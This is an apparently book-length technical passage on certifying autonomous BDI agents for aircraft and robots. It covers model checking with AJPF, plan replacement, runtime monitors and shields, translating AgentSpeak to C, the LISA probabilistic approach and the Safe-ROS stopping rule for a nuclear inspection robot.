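The agent carries out everything between `lock` and `unlock` as a single step. Without them, it might delete its old direction and then switch to another plan before recording the new direction. Remote Agent stopped in flight because its code lacked this kind of protection. Gwendolen makes the protection easy to write, but programmers still have to remember to include it.

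This plan adds the belief `objectIsApproaching` only after setting the direction to right, so the order of its steps partly guarantees the first formula. If a programmer deleted `+objectIsApproaching` here and no other plan added it, the formula would still hold, because it applies only when the agent has that belief, and the agent never would. A certifier should also ask for proof that the agent acquires the belief whenever the sensor reports an aircraft ahead.

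To test the method, the group planted an error. The altered agent no longer prioritized collision avoidance over navigation, so it would start turning right and then turn left. The model checker found the error when it checked the first formula.

The group then added an exception to a rule the agent follows. If the approaching aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a right turn by the agent would make a collision more likely, so the new agent turns left. The group split the first formula into three, for an approaching aircraft that intends to turn right, one that intends to turn left and one whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all three. A certifier can read this exception in the program, but the agent has only the exceptions that somebody thought of.

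### What the model checker explores

The model checker for Gwendolen is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which extends a later version of the tool that the Ames group used on Remote Agent's deadlock. Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, and AJPF runs it on a virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in the execution and try a different branch. This lets AJPF check the agent program directly, without anyone first rewriting it by hand as a model, as the Ames group did with part of Remote Agent's executive.

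*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) defines a state as the states of all the agents and their environment at one point in a run. An agent's state includes its beliefs, goals and intentions, which AJPF looks up to evaluate a formula. B *f* is true if *f* follows from the agent's stored beliefs. I *f*, for "intends", is true if *f* is one of the agent's goals and it has selected a plan to achieve it. A *f* is true if the last action that changed the environment was the agent's action *f*.

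Engineers first list the *percepts* the agent can receive, which are the messages its sensors and other subsystems may send. The environment is a small Java program that picks percepts at random whenever the agent requests them, without simulating the air or ground. AJPF explores every possible result of each random choice. With three yes-or-no percepts, there are eight possibilities per request and over a billion possible histories after ten requests. Many histories lead to the same state, however, and AJPF doesn't need to explore what follows from a state more than once.

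The model is cautious because it allows arbitrary percepts. It includes histories that could never happen, such as an obstacle that appears and vanishes at every request, so a property that passes the check holds whatever the sensors report. However, many desirable properties fail. For example, nobody can prove that a drone eventually lands if the model allows the landing site to be occupied forever.

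It also limits what the result is about. An ordinary safety property has the form □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, which concerns only the agent's beliefs. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, argue that nobody can have a precise model of the real world, so engineers should prove that the agent never chooses what it believes to be dangerous. They write this as

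B(φ → ◊bad) → ¬I φ

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it doesn't intend φ. The paper compares this with how people judge a human operator, who has acted safely if they considered the available information and competently chose the safest option.

That comparison is reasonable for assigning blame but less useful for preventing accidents. The drone that uses the six-motor energy figure and flies towards the distant field has chosen well given its beliefs, but still comes down on the houses. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that somebody must separately analyse how accurate the beliefs are.

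Engineers can extend a proof about an agent's beliefs to the world by adding assumptions. Dennis and colleagues did this for a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a buried person. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. The researchers then assumed that the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, that the robot is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. A separate logic tool combined these assumptions with AJPF's result to prove that the robot finds the person. The proof fails if the person can move. A certifier can challenge each assumption because it is written as a formula, while assumptions in a detailed simulation may be hidden in its code.

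### The fuel belief that stayed

The group's larger study, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014), describes an agent called the Executive, built for a simulated aircraft. The Executive directs a flight from the ramp at one airport to the ramp at another. It polls seven subsystems in turn for updates, including air traffic control, the fuel gauge, the detect-and-avoid sensor and a route planner. Polling in turn stops the subsystems from flooding the agent with messages and reduces the number of states to check.

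Some of the 23 properties came from the Rules of the Air, and others came from interviews with experts about airmanship. Some of the airmanship requirements would sound odd to a pilot, such as the requirement that the agent eventually stop trying to complete a mission it has already completed.

One property concerned old information:

□(B fuel(level, *L*, *N*) → ◊¬B fuel(level, *L*, *N*))

Whenever the agent believes that message number *N* gave a fuel level of *L*, it must eventually drop that belief. Otherwise it could hold two fuel levels at once and use the wrong one to approve a route. AJPF found that the agent violated this property, so the group corrected the program and ran the check again.

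| | Faulty program | Corrected program |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Violation found | No errors |
| New states | 28 | 365 |
| Java instructions | 564 million | 1.69 billion |
| Running time | 5 min 41 s | 1 h 58 min 46 s |

The second run took about 20 seconds per new state. Java PathFinder is slow because it steps through the whole interpreter, so a small change in the agent's beliefs can take millions of Java instructions. In the 2011 study, SPIN checked the simpler hand-written model in milliseconds.

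The counterexample showed the aircraft parked at its destination with a leftover fuel belief, so the group first examined the plans for landing, which turned out to be correct. The fault was in the taxi planning before take-off. The agent received a fuel level at three points in the mission but deleted it at only two, and the group fixed this by adding one deed to the taxi planning to delete it there.

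Flight simulation had missed this error because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel, so a wrong fuel level never changed a decision. Finding this error is good evidence for model checking, and better evidence than finding the planted error of 2011, because this one was accidental.

### What the agent leaves to the planner

The proofs depend on the subsystems working. Webster and colleagues assume accurate sensors, a flight control system that follows instructions and a planner whose routes avoid other aircraft. Their property for an approaching aircraft is

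□(B intruderAircraft → ◊B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

After the agent enters the emergency phase, the planner computes a route to the right and around the other aircraft. The proof does not cover this route, which is the plan the system generates at runtime. The agent can inspect a summary of each route, with its duration, fuel and a safety value, but the planner supplies those figures. The formula also sets no deadline, so an agent that changed phase a minute too late would still satisfy it.

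The group used the same formula for three rules: to turn right, to avoid danger of collision, and to take all possible measures against a collision. They justified the third use by arguing that the Executive can do nothing else to avoid a collision. This is true of their design, but a regulator might reply that the design should include more measures.

The group needed a different environment to check rules about distances. For the rule that the aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from others, they modelled one other aircraft flying straight at it at the same height. They had AJPF vary the range of the detect-and-avoid sensor from 5,096 to 6,096 metres in one-metre steps, and the aircraft maintained the required separation in all 1,001 cases.

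The group then compared the model with a flight simulator, with the sensor at its full range of 20,000 feet. The closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator. The modelled aircraft changed heading instantly, whereas the simulated one turned at 0.83 degrees a second. With that turn rate added, the model gave 929 feet, and the 500-foot property still held for every sensor range. The model still keeps the aircraft 109 feet further apart than the simulator does, which is the unsafe direction for an error. This matters little with a margin of several hundred feet, but a rule with a tighter margin could pass in the model and fail in flight.

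More physical detail can also make a check less general. Webster and colleagues point out that if no aircraft in a detailed model approaches head-on, the sensor never reports a head-on approach, so AJPF never examines the agent's response to one. They recommend using several environment models, from ones with only percepts to ones with explicit positions.

### Reasons that a certifier can read

Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that engineers need to know why autonomous software makes a choice, as well as what it does and when. A neural network or a genetic algorithm can control an aircraft, but the reasons for its choices are usually opaque. A BDI agent stores the beliefs, goals and plans behind each decision, so engineers can write formulas about them beforehand and read them afterwards. Engineers writing a conventional safety case usually assume that the pilot means well, but they can examine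 an agent's intentions directly.

An expressive language also makes it easier to state what the agent should do when things go wrong. A goal to *achieve* something stays active until the agent believes it has succeeded, so if one plan fails, the agent can try another, and the programmer doesn't have to write out every combination. In a program without goals, the programmer has to build this behaviour from variables and loops, and the properties given to the model checker can't refer to intentions.

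Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) extend the argument about reasons in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*. Their design routes all of a robot's information through a "Central Executive", which consists of a BDI agent and a program that explains the agent's decisions. The design uses machine learning only for narrower tasks, such as recognising objects. Their example is a rover that measures radiation among drums of nuclear waste.

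An operator could ask why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, and the agent would answer that the rover's sensors reported an obstacle on the way to B. An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to a waypoint too close to a drum. The agent would then test the instruction internally, without moving the rover, and report which rule prevents it. A regulator could question the software somewhat as an examiner questions a candidate, starting in simulation before anyone connects the agent to a robot.

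Luckcuck and colleagues proposed the architecture but had not yet implemented it. It relies on plans that people write in advance, although Luckcuck and colleagues expect it to work with learned plans too if both the agent and the explainer have access to them. Its explanations would trace the agent's decisions back only as far as its beliefs. If the vision system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the rover will report that it saw an obstacle. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest attaching the image so that the operator can check.

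The flexibility of expressive languages also allows plans to interfere with each other. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a satellite agent that was repairing a thruster and returning to its path when it received a message to move elsewhere. Its goals and plans could interact so that it tried to go to two places at once. Each plan looked sensible by itself, but a failed proof attempt exposed the bug. According to Webster and colleagues, AJPF itself would need to be qualified before a regulator could accept its output as evidence.

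### Replacing an action that no longer works

All these proofs cover a fixed set of plans. If a part wears out or a route is blocked, some of those plans stop working, and the agent may need new ones that AJPF has never checked.

In 2019, Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher, in *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents*, proposed a way to repair the plan library. Gwendolen normally leaves the effects of actions to the environment, so the agent can't work out which action might replace another. They therefore describe each action as a *capability*, with the conditions it needs and the effects it has:

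{at(*X*₁), *X*₁ ≠ *X*₂} move(*X*₁, *X*₂) {¬at(*X*₁), at(*X*₂)}

A plan is described in the same way. Suppose a Mars rover plans to drive to a rock, collect a sample, drive to a transmission point and send the data. If an obstacle blocks the second drive, the agent can replace `move(X2, X3)` with `move(X2, X4)` followed by `move(X4, X3)` to go around it.

Cardoso and colleagues call a replacement *rational* if the new plan is valid for the old plan's description. The starting conditions in that description must guarantee those of the new plan's first capability, each later capability's conditions must hold when it starts, and the description's stated result must hold at the end. Cardoso and colleagues assume that nothing else changes the world and no other plan runs in the meantime, and they don't claim that the new plan will always work in practice.

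Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, outline how an agent could notice that an action has failed, using a self-model that lists its actions and their expected effects. An action starts as "functional", becomes "suspect" when it fails and "deprecated" after repeated failures. The agent then looks for a replacement among its existing actions, or learns a new description of what the action now does. For example, if a rover's drive action starts taking longer, the rover could record the new duration and keep using the action.

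*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* is a position paper and contains no experiment. Its draft monitoring algorithm compares an action's expected effects with the observed ones while the action is running, and reports failure at the first mismatch. If implemented exactly as written, the algorithm would report a rover's drive as failed as soon as the rover set off, because it hadn't arrived yet. The paper also recommends separate conditions for success, failure and abandonment, which would solve this problem.

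Stringer and colleagues warn that their approach may not suit autonomous drones, where learning from failure can be unsafe. They suggest a controlled stop instead. A six-rotor drone with one failed motor has to land to make a controlled stop, so it still needs a plan.

### Which proofs survive the change

A rational replacement for a plan must achieve the same result from the same starting conditions, but it can take any steps in between. If the drone replaces a blocked route to the gravel yard with a detour over a motorway, the new plan starts from the same conditions and still ends in the yard, so it counts as a rational replacement. But any earlier proof that the drone avoids the motorway no longer applies.

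Proofs about the whole agent are harder to preserve when a plan is replaced. AJPF explored the old plans in every order in which they could run, and the satellite's bug shows that plans can fail in combination even when each works alone. Cardoso and colleagues therefore repeat the model checking after a replacement, during an offline period such as a rover's night. Stringer and colleagues also assume a new check after a change, but leave open which changes would not need one.

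The 2014 running times suggest how long this might take. Checking the fuel property alone took almost two hours. If all 23 properties took that long, checking them one after another would take nearly two days. A rover could wait, or engineers on Earth could do the work, but the drone over the chimney has only a few minutes.

Some proofs still hold when an agent gets a new plan. A proof about the language, such as a guarantee that every plan ends, covers any new plan written in that language. Proofs about other agents can hold too. Dennis and colleagues proved separately that their search robot sends a message when it finds a person and that a lifting robot responds by freeing the person. If only the lifting robot's plans change, engineers can keep the first proof and repeat the second. This is a good reason to divide a system into agents with narrow jobs.

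Engineers could also check the substitutions in advance. If ten of the drone's actions each have two possible substitutes, engineers can model check the 20 libraries that differ from the original by one substitution. Covering every combination would mean checking 59,049 libraries, so the drone would need a fallback for most cases where several actions fail.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A proof can also stop applying when no plan has changed, as the search robot's does when the buried person moves. To address this, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018), describe the environment with a *trace expression*, a notation for the sequences of events that may occur. Before operation, this description restricts the percepts that AJPF explores. During operation, a monitor generated from the same description checks the real percepts against it. If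 a forbidden sequence occurs, the monitor reports that the proof no longer covers the situation.

For the drone, the description might state that a failed motor never restarts. This would remove many histories from the search and might make it possible to prove that the drone always finishes an emergency landing. If a loose connector then made the motor cut in and out, the monitor would raise an alarm at the first restart. Using a single description also prevents the common mistake of updating the model for the proof but forgetting to update the monitor.

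The group later applied the method to an autonomous cruise control and a simulated Curiosity rover. These examples show that such a monitor can be built, but they give little evidence of how often it would raise false alarms in service. The monitor also detects only the events in its description, so it would detect the drone's excessive energy use only if an engineer had defined an event such as "consumption above 20 watt-hours per kilometre". Its alarm indicates that the proof no longer applies, but not what the agent should do next.

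### Shields around plans

Ferrando and Cardoso proposed attaching a response to the plans themselves in *Safety Shields, an Automated Failure Handling Mechanism for BDI Agents* (2022). They returned to the idea in *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement* (2023). A *safety shield* is a monitored property that belongs to a particular plan. In runtime enforcement, the program intervenes to keep the property true, whereas an ordinary monitor only reports that it has become false.

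BDI languages already let programmers write a plan for what to do when another plan fails. The agent usually starts this backup plan only after an action has reported failure, but an action can succeed while making the situation dangerous. For example, the drone may fly towards the yard as commanded while its battery drains too fast. A shield on the flight plan could require enough charge for the descent at all times, and make the agent abandon the flight and choose another landing site when the charge gets close to that minimum.

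The definition of a rational replacement doesn't cover what must stay true while the plan runs, but the shield could specify this. If the drone's route changes but the shield doesn't, a rule against crossing the motorway still applies to the detour. A certifier could examine the shield before flight, even though the new route doesn't exist yet.

Like any run-time guard, a shield has to act while a safe alternative remains. If the drone is already over the motorway with too little charge to reach anywhere else, stopping its flight to the yard doesn't help. The shield therefore needs a prediction of how far the drone can still fly on five motors.

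## Cutting an agent language down to what can be certified

AJPF is slow because it steps through an agent's Java interpreter as well as the agent, and a certifier would need evidence about that interpreter too. Three research groups have tried to reduce this burden while keeping plans that react to events. A group at Oxford translated AgentSpeak into C, so the deployed system doesn't need an interpreter. One at Sheffield simplified the reasoning cycle enough for a script to turn an agent into a probabilistic model. One at Manchester kept an expressive agent language but wrote only one plan in it.

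### AgentSpeak without an interpreter

In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues had already translated AgentSpeak programs into PROMELA or Java so that SPIN or Java PathFinder could check them. In *From AgentSpeak to C for Safety Considerations in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Bucheli, Kroening and colleagues (2015) instead translated AgentSpeak into C, which much flight software already uses. They published a prototype of the translator, *AgentSpeakTranslator* (2015), and an adapted control package for a small quadcopter, *modified tum_ardrone* (2015).

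C has no beliefs, goals or intentions, so a translator from AgentSpeak to C has to build them from variables and functions. It also has to set limits that AgentSpeak doesn't have. A drone programmed in AgentSpeak can hold any number of beliefs of the form `clear(X)`, but in C without dynamic memory, the array that stores them needs a size fixed in advance, for example one bit for each of 40 landing sites.

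Loops are harder to translate because AgentSpeak programmers often write them as plans that end by setting their own goal again, such as a plan for `patrol` whose last step is the goal `patrol`. The obvious translation is a C function that calls itself, which MISRA C forbids. The translator can turn the plan into an ordinary loop, keep a stack of limited depth, or reject the plan. The table of unfinished plans needs a limit too. If it has eight rows and a ninth event arrives, the program has to drop something. Each limit adds a way for the agent to fail, and the engineers have to show that the failure can't happen or does no harm.

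In return, much of the ordinary certification evidence becomes useful again. With an interpreter, a few tests could reach full structural coverage no matter how many plans the library held. After translation, each plan's guard is an `if` statement, so the coverage report shows which guards are untested. Engineers can add up stack usage by hand, and a reviewer can trace a requirement to a plan and then to its C code.

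Under DO-178C, the team must either qualify the translator as a tool, by gathering evidence that its output is correct, or verify the generated C as if a person had written it. Verifying the C is more realistic for a research prototype, but it means reviewing code that wasn't written for people to read.

### What an unwinding bound proves

A translation to C also makes it possible to use *bounded model checking*, which examines all runs of a program up to a chosen length. Kroening is one of the original developers of CBMC, a widely used tool of this kind. Here is a piece of C that picks the nearest clear landing site:

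```
int best = -1;
for (int i = 0; i < n_sites; i++) {
  if (clear[i] && (best < 0 || dist[i] < dist[best])) { best = i; }
}
assert(best < 0 || clear[best]);
```

The last line states the property that any chosen site is clear. With an *unwinding bound* of 10, the tool replaces the loop with ten copies of its body. It turns the result into a logical formula, adds the negation of the property, and looks for values of `clear`, `dist` and `n_sites` that satisfy the combined formula. If it finds some, they are a counterexample. If none exist, no run with ten or fewer passes through the loop can choose an occupied site.

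Checking 10 copies of the loop doesn't cover a drone with 40 sites on its list. The tool can detect this gap by adding an *unwinding assertion* after the last copy, which states that the loop has finished. With a bound of 10, a list of 11 sites violates the assertion, and the tool reports that the bound is too small. With a bound of 40 and a list that can't exceed 40 sites, the assertion holds and the result is a proof for every possible input to this code. An engineer can also switch the assertions off, in which case the tool ignores longer runs and may still report success. A certifier should ask which setting the team used.

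No bound is large enough for the agent's main reasoning cycle, because the cycle repeats until someone switches the drone off. At ten cycles a second, a bound of 100 cycles covers ten seconds of flight. If the program numbers its messages with an eight-bit counter, the counter returns to zero after 255, and a fault at that moment would occur well beyond the bound.

Engineers can get around this with induction. They write down an invariant, such as "if a motor has failed, the inspection plan is not among the unfinished plans". The tool checks that the invariant holds at the start, and that a single cycle from *any* state that satisfies it leads to another such state. Together, the two checks cover a flight of any length. It is hard to find an invariant strong enough to still hold after a cycle, because "any state" includes many that the drone could never reach, and these cause false alarms.

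Bounded model checking can also produce tests. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (Sun, Brain and colleagues) uses it to generate tests from formal low-level requirements for avionics software. The tests were good enough to replace ones that engineers had been writing by hand under DO-178 guidance. This is probably easier for an aviation company to adopt than a proof, because the certifier still receives ordinary tests.

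### LISA and its probabilities

In *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, Izzo, Qu and Veres at Sheffield modified the agent language Jason to create the Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA). It keeps only one of Jason's three selection functions, the one that chooses a plan. In each cycle, LISA handles every waiting event and executes the next action of every unfinished plan. If two four-step plans start in the same cycle and no action has to wait, LISA can run them in only one way, whereas Jason could interleave them in 70 ways.

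Running plans side by side has its own risk, because one plan may command a left turn in the same cycle as another commands a right turn. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* gives a query for finding such conflicts:

```
Pmax=? [F (plan_2 = 1 & plan_4 = 2)]
```

This query computes the highest probability that plan 2 will at some point be at its first step, "go left", while plan 4 is at its second, "go right".

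LISA also treats goals as beliefs. This makes the model smaller but loses the persistent goals that let a Gwendolen agent try another plan after a failure. In LISA, a belief triggers plans when it first appears, and the programmer has to write a separate plan for failure. To make this possible, each action adds a new belief recording success, partial success or failure. LISA isn't smaller in every respect, since it lets logical rules change the agent's beliefs, which the main book on Jason advises against.

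At the end of cycle *t*, the agent's state is

*s*ₜ = {*B*ₜ, *E*ₜ, λₜ}

where *B*ₜ is the set of current beliefs, *E*ₜ the set of current events and λₜ the position reached in every plan. An agent with six possible beliefs and three four-step plans has at most 2⁶ × 2⁶ × 5³ = 512,000 states, since each plan is either idle or at one of its four steps.

The programmer supplies a probability for each percept and each outcome of an action, along with the mean and variance of the delay in cycles. If no two plans share a triggering condition, the agent is modelled as a *discrete-time Markov chain*, in which each state has a fixed probability of leading to each next state. If the same event can trigger two plans, the agent is modelled as a *Markov decision process*, which leaves the choice between them open. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* had claimed that a Markov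 chain always suffices, but the later paper limited this claim to agents whose plans all have different triggers.

A script translates the agent program into the input language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, in tens of milliseconds. The case study is an uncrewed boat that searches an area of sea for mines. When the sea gets too rough, the boat waits for instructions, and the model assumes that the operators tell it to continue with probability 0.6 and to abort with probability 0.4. PRISM computed the minimum probability that the boat completes its mission within 100 steps, for two versions of the agent:

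| | Markov decision process | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| States | 270,268 | 157,072 |
| Time to build the model | 38.1 s | 38.1 s |
| Time to answer the query | 1.9 s | 2.1 s |
| Minimum probability of success | 0.6357 | 0.6389 |

*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* describes the query times as consistent with the difference in model size, but the smaller model took slightly longer, by too little to mean much. PRISM looks much faster than AJPF, but AJPF runs the agent program itself, while PRISM explores a model that the script derived from the program. In the software that Izzo (2017) describes in *Verification-driven design and programming of autonomous robots*, the agent's reasoning cycle runs as a Matlab function. A certifier would want evidence that this function and the generated model behave the same way, because otherwise PRISM's results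 may not apply to the agent that actually runs.

### How much the probabilities matter

A smaller example from the first LISA paper can be worked through by hand. A boat with 15 units of fuel has to explore two areas of five blocks each. It needs one unit to reach the first area, one to cross to the second and one to get home. Exploring a block takes one unit of fuel in good weather and two in bad weather, and the chance of bad weather is 0.1 at each block.

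In good weather the whole trip takes 13 units, so the boat can afford two blocks of bad weather. If it always finishes one area before crossing to the other, the probability of at most two bad blocks out of ten is

0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.93

If the real chance of bad weather is 0.2, the same sum gives a success probability of about 0.68. With the same agent program and model checker, the boat now fails about a third of the time instead of one time in fourteen. LISA's theorems assume that the programmer knows these distributions, and reporting the case study's results to four decimal places isn't evidence that anyone knows them.

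LISA's designers propose two ways of using PRISM during operation. In the first, the agent asks a fixed set of questions about the future, starting from its present state, and turns the answers into beliefs. In the second, when several plans could respond to an event, PRISM estimates each plan's probability of success and the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate. Wrong probabilities do less damage in the second, because the agent only uses them to compare plans. If the model overestimates every plan's chances by about the same amount, the agent still picks the plan most likely to succeed.

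Izzo, Qu and Veres ran these timings on a dual-core laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, not on a vehicle. The boat can build the model before it leaves port and needs only the two-second query at sea. The drone over the chimney would need six seconds to compare three landing plans at two seconds each, which may be acceptable. But this works only if the model already includes the effects of flying on five motors. If the drone had to change the probabilities after the failure and rebuild the model, it would have to hover for another 38 seconds even if its computer were as fast as the laptop, and it is probably slower.

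### One plan for a nuclear inspection robot

The Manchester group reduced the agent's job instead of its language. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) fitted a four-wheeled inspection robot with a separate safety system. The robot's ordinary software is unverified. It uses ROS, a popular framework for connecting robot programs, and plans routes between inspection points. The safety system monitors the laser scanner and must stop the robot immediately when an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres.

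The decision to stop is one plan in Gwendolen:

```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

A Java program reads each scan, finds the shortest range and gives the agent the belief `too_close` if that range is below 0.05 metres. The plan then runs `stop_moving`, which sends a message to the orchestrator, a small Python program between the route planner and the wheels. The orchestrator normally passes velocity commands on unchanged, but after a stop message it sends commands for zero velocity.

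Benjumea and colleagues wrote the requirement in FRET, a NASA tool that turns structured English into temporal logic, and then gave it to AJPF in this form:

□(B too_close → ◇ B stopped)

The formula requires that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. It leaves out the word "immediately" because AJPF can't express deadlines. A robot that stopped an hour after hitting a drum of waste would satisfy it. At half a metre a second, the robot covers the 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so leaving out the deadline removes most of the requirement.

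AJPF reported that the property holds, but the result may be vacuous. Like the Liverpool group's formula for approaching aircraft, the property holds automatically if the agent never acquires the belief in its first part, here `too_close`. The verification environment printed in *Safe-ROS* randomly chooses whether to give the agent the belief `stopped` and supplies no other belief. Unless another part of the environment supplies `too_close`, AJPF never ran the plan. Anyone with the code can test this by using AJPF to check □¬B too_close. If that property also holds, the original result is vacuous, and adding a random choice about whether to supply `too_close` would fix it.

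Even then the formula would be weak, because the plan's last step adds the belief `stopped`. Once the agent has sent the command, it believes it has stopped, whether or not the wheels are still turning. Proving a formula about the agent's action, □(B too_close → ◇ A stop_moving), would at least show that the agent sends the command.

The 0.05 threshold is in the Java program that reads the scans. The verification environment replaces that program, so AJPF's result would be the same if a programmer had typed 0.005. The code also has to allow for the distance between the scanner and the edge of the robot, because a laser scanner measures distance from itself.

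### What the Dafny proof covers

For the orchestrator, Benjumea and colleagues used Dafny, a language in which programmers state what each method must achieve and a verifier tries to prove it for all inputs. They rewrote the core of the Python program by hand as a model with one variable, `stop_requested`. Dafny proved that the method that handles velocity commands returns zero velocity when `stop_requested` is true and returns the command unchanged when it is false.

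This proof is small but useful, since it shows that the route planner can't override a stop. It doesn't guarantee that the robot will stop, because the method runs only when a new velocity command arrives, and the method that receives the stop message only sets the variable. If the route planner crashed right after commanding the robot forwards, the orchestrator would have no further command to replace. The robot would then stop only if its wheel controller halts by itself when commands cease, or if the Python program sends a zero command that the model leaves out.

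The other gap concerns how a stop ends. In the Dafny model, the robot stays stopped until a message sets `stop_requested` to false. The printed Java code only ever sends true, so someone would have to release the robot. According to the text of *Safe-ROS*, normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive. But the plan is triggered only when a belief is added, so the agent sends no new stop signal while the obstacle stays put and it keeps believing `too_close`. Under the text's rule, the robot could therefore start moving again with the obstacle still in front of it.

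The group also tested the robot on a mission with three inspection points. In a simulated waste store, the route planner brought the robot too close to walls and drums so often that the team had to adjust the planner's settings, and the safety system still intervened several times afterwards. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, the team moved obstacles from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time. *Safe-ROS* doesn't give the number of trials or the stopping distances. The University of Manchester's *Simulating the A&V Robot Lab for use in Corroborative Verification* (2026), a project outline, notes that the simulation and the physical tests used different rooms, and proposes simulating the laboratory so researchers can compare the results.

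Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The safety system is meant to be independent of the system it supervises, but in the prototype the two share the laser scanner, the computer and some software, so a blind scanner would disable both. Nobody had verified the operating system. Stopping may also be the wrong response, for example if the robot halts next to a strong source of radiation. They also concede that a simple hardware cut-off could do everything the agent now does, but they chose an agent because they want later versions to do more, such as leading the robot back to the door along stored waypoints.

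### The stopping rule in two languages

The same rule is a few lines of C, here for a scanner that returns 720 readings in millimetres:

```
void safety_step(void) {
  bool too_close = false;
  for (int i = 0; i < 720; i++) {
    if (range_mm[i] < 50) { too_close = true; }
  }
  if (too_close) { stop_moving(); }
}
```

The agent's plan is shorter and easier to read, but a certifier needs much more evidence for it.

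| Evidence about | Gwendolen plan | C function |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Gwendolen, the Java program around it and the Java virtual machine | None, though the compiler needs evidence in both cases |
| Memory | Java must never run out during a mission | 1,440 bytes for the readings and a small, fixed stack |
| Timing | Worst case for the interpreter, the garbage collector and the network link to ROS | 720 passes through a loop |
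| Traceability | From the requirement to the plan, and separately to the Java code with the threshold | From the requirement to one comparison |
| Proof | AJPF, on what the agent believes | Bounded model checking, on whether the function calls `stop_moving` |

At ten instructions per pass, the loop's 720 passes take less than a tenth of a millisecond on a 100-megahertz processor that executes one instruction per clock cycle. A bounded model checker can cover every pass, so the unwinding assertion holds and the result is complete. SPARK could provide a similar proof, and this rule alone would not be a reason to choose the agent.

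Some evidence is the same for both versions. The engineers have to show that the scanner detects glass and thin cables, that its readings aren't stale, and that the brakes work within 5 centimetres.

### A second goal and a failed action

Now suppose that the robot must also return to the door when its battery runs low. It should drive along the main aisle and, if that fails, use a side passage. In the AgentSpeak style, five plans are enough:

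```
+too_close                       <- stop_moving.
+battery_low                     <- !at(door).
+!at(door) : not blocked(aisle)  <- drive(aisle).
+!at(door) : blocked(aisle)      <- drive(side_passage).
-!at(door) : not blocked(aisle)  <- +blocked(aisle); !at(door).
```

An exclamation mark marks a goal, and `-!at(door)` is the event that occurs when a plan for reaching the door has failed. A reviewer can compare each line with a sentence of the requirement.

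In C, the programmer has to record what the robot is currently trying to do:

```
switch (mode) {
  case INSPECT:
    if (battery_low) { drive(AISLE); mode = IN_AISLE; }
    break;
  case IN_AISLE:
    if (at_door) { mode = DONE; }
    else if (drive_failed) { drive(SIDE); mode = IN_SIDE; }
    break;
  case IN_SIDE:
    if (at_door) { mode = DONE; }
    else if (drive_failed) { mode = STUCK; }
    break;
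  default:
    break;
}
if (too_close) { stop_moving(); }
```

This still looks manageable, and each line is reasonable, but it contains a fault that a reviewer finds only by following several cycles in order. Suppose a barrel in the aisle stops the robot, and the drive system reports any forced stop as a failure. In the next cycle, the program starts the drive through the side passage, but its last line stops the robot at once because the barrel is still there. One cycle later, the program receives another failure report and gives up, so the robot never tries the side passage.

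The agent version has a different and more dangerous fault. The stopping plan runs when the belief `too_close` appears. After the robot stops at the barrel and the drive fails, the agent marks the aisle as blocked and starts driving to the side passage. The belief `too_close` has been present all along, so there is no new event, and nothing stops the robot if its route leads into the barrel. The C program avoids this problem because it tests the distance in every cycle. In PLEXIL, an invariant on the driving node would abort the drive whenever the robot is too close.

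Both faults stem from a gap in the requirement, which specifies when the robot must stop but not how it may move again. Someone has to decide whether it may reverse away from an obstacle, at what speed, and with whose permission.

Fixing the C program takes another mode for waiting and a variable that records what the robot was doing before. Adding a goal that can run at the same time, such as sending a radiation reading every minute even while the robot drives, multiplies the combinations of modes. If that goal has four modes, the program has 5 × 4 = 20 combinations, not counting the new waiting mode, and another such goal raises the total to 80. The programmer can avoid listing them all by keeping a separate mode for each goal, a table of unfinished goals, and a rule for which goal controls the wheels. The result is most of a BDI interpreter, but written for one robot and without a published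 semantics.

A model checker handles this growth better than a reviewer. The C program above has five modes and four yes-or-no inputs, which give 80 cases, and CBMC could easily check thousands. But a model checker verifies only the properties that someone thought to write down, so a certifier still needs a program that people can read.

One remedy is to divide the work more finely. In *Architectural Design of a Safe Mission Manager for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Usach, Vila and Torens separate detecting events, choosing a response and executing it, and use formal methods to verify the policy for choosing responses. They also assign these parts to partitioned avionics, in which each partition has its own memory and processor time. Such partitioning would address part of the shared-hardware problem in Safe-ROS.

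For the inspection robot, it seems sensible to keep the stopping rule in C on its own processor, where it runs in every cycle and keeps the robot stopped until the way is clear. The goals that can fail and need alternatives could stay in an agent language, and a translator like that of Bucheli and colleagues could remove the interpreter from that part too. The agent's plans would then need less rigorous evidence that they avoid collisions. They would still need equally rigorous evidence that they don't leave the robot parked beside a source of radiation, because the stopping rule can't prevent that.

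## Checking each new plan with a verified program

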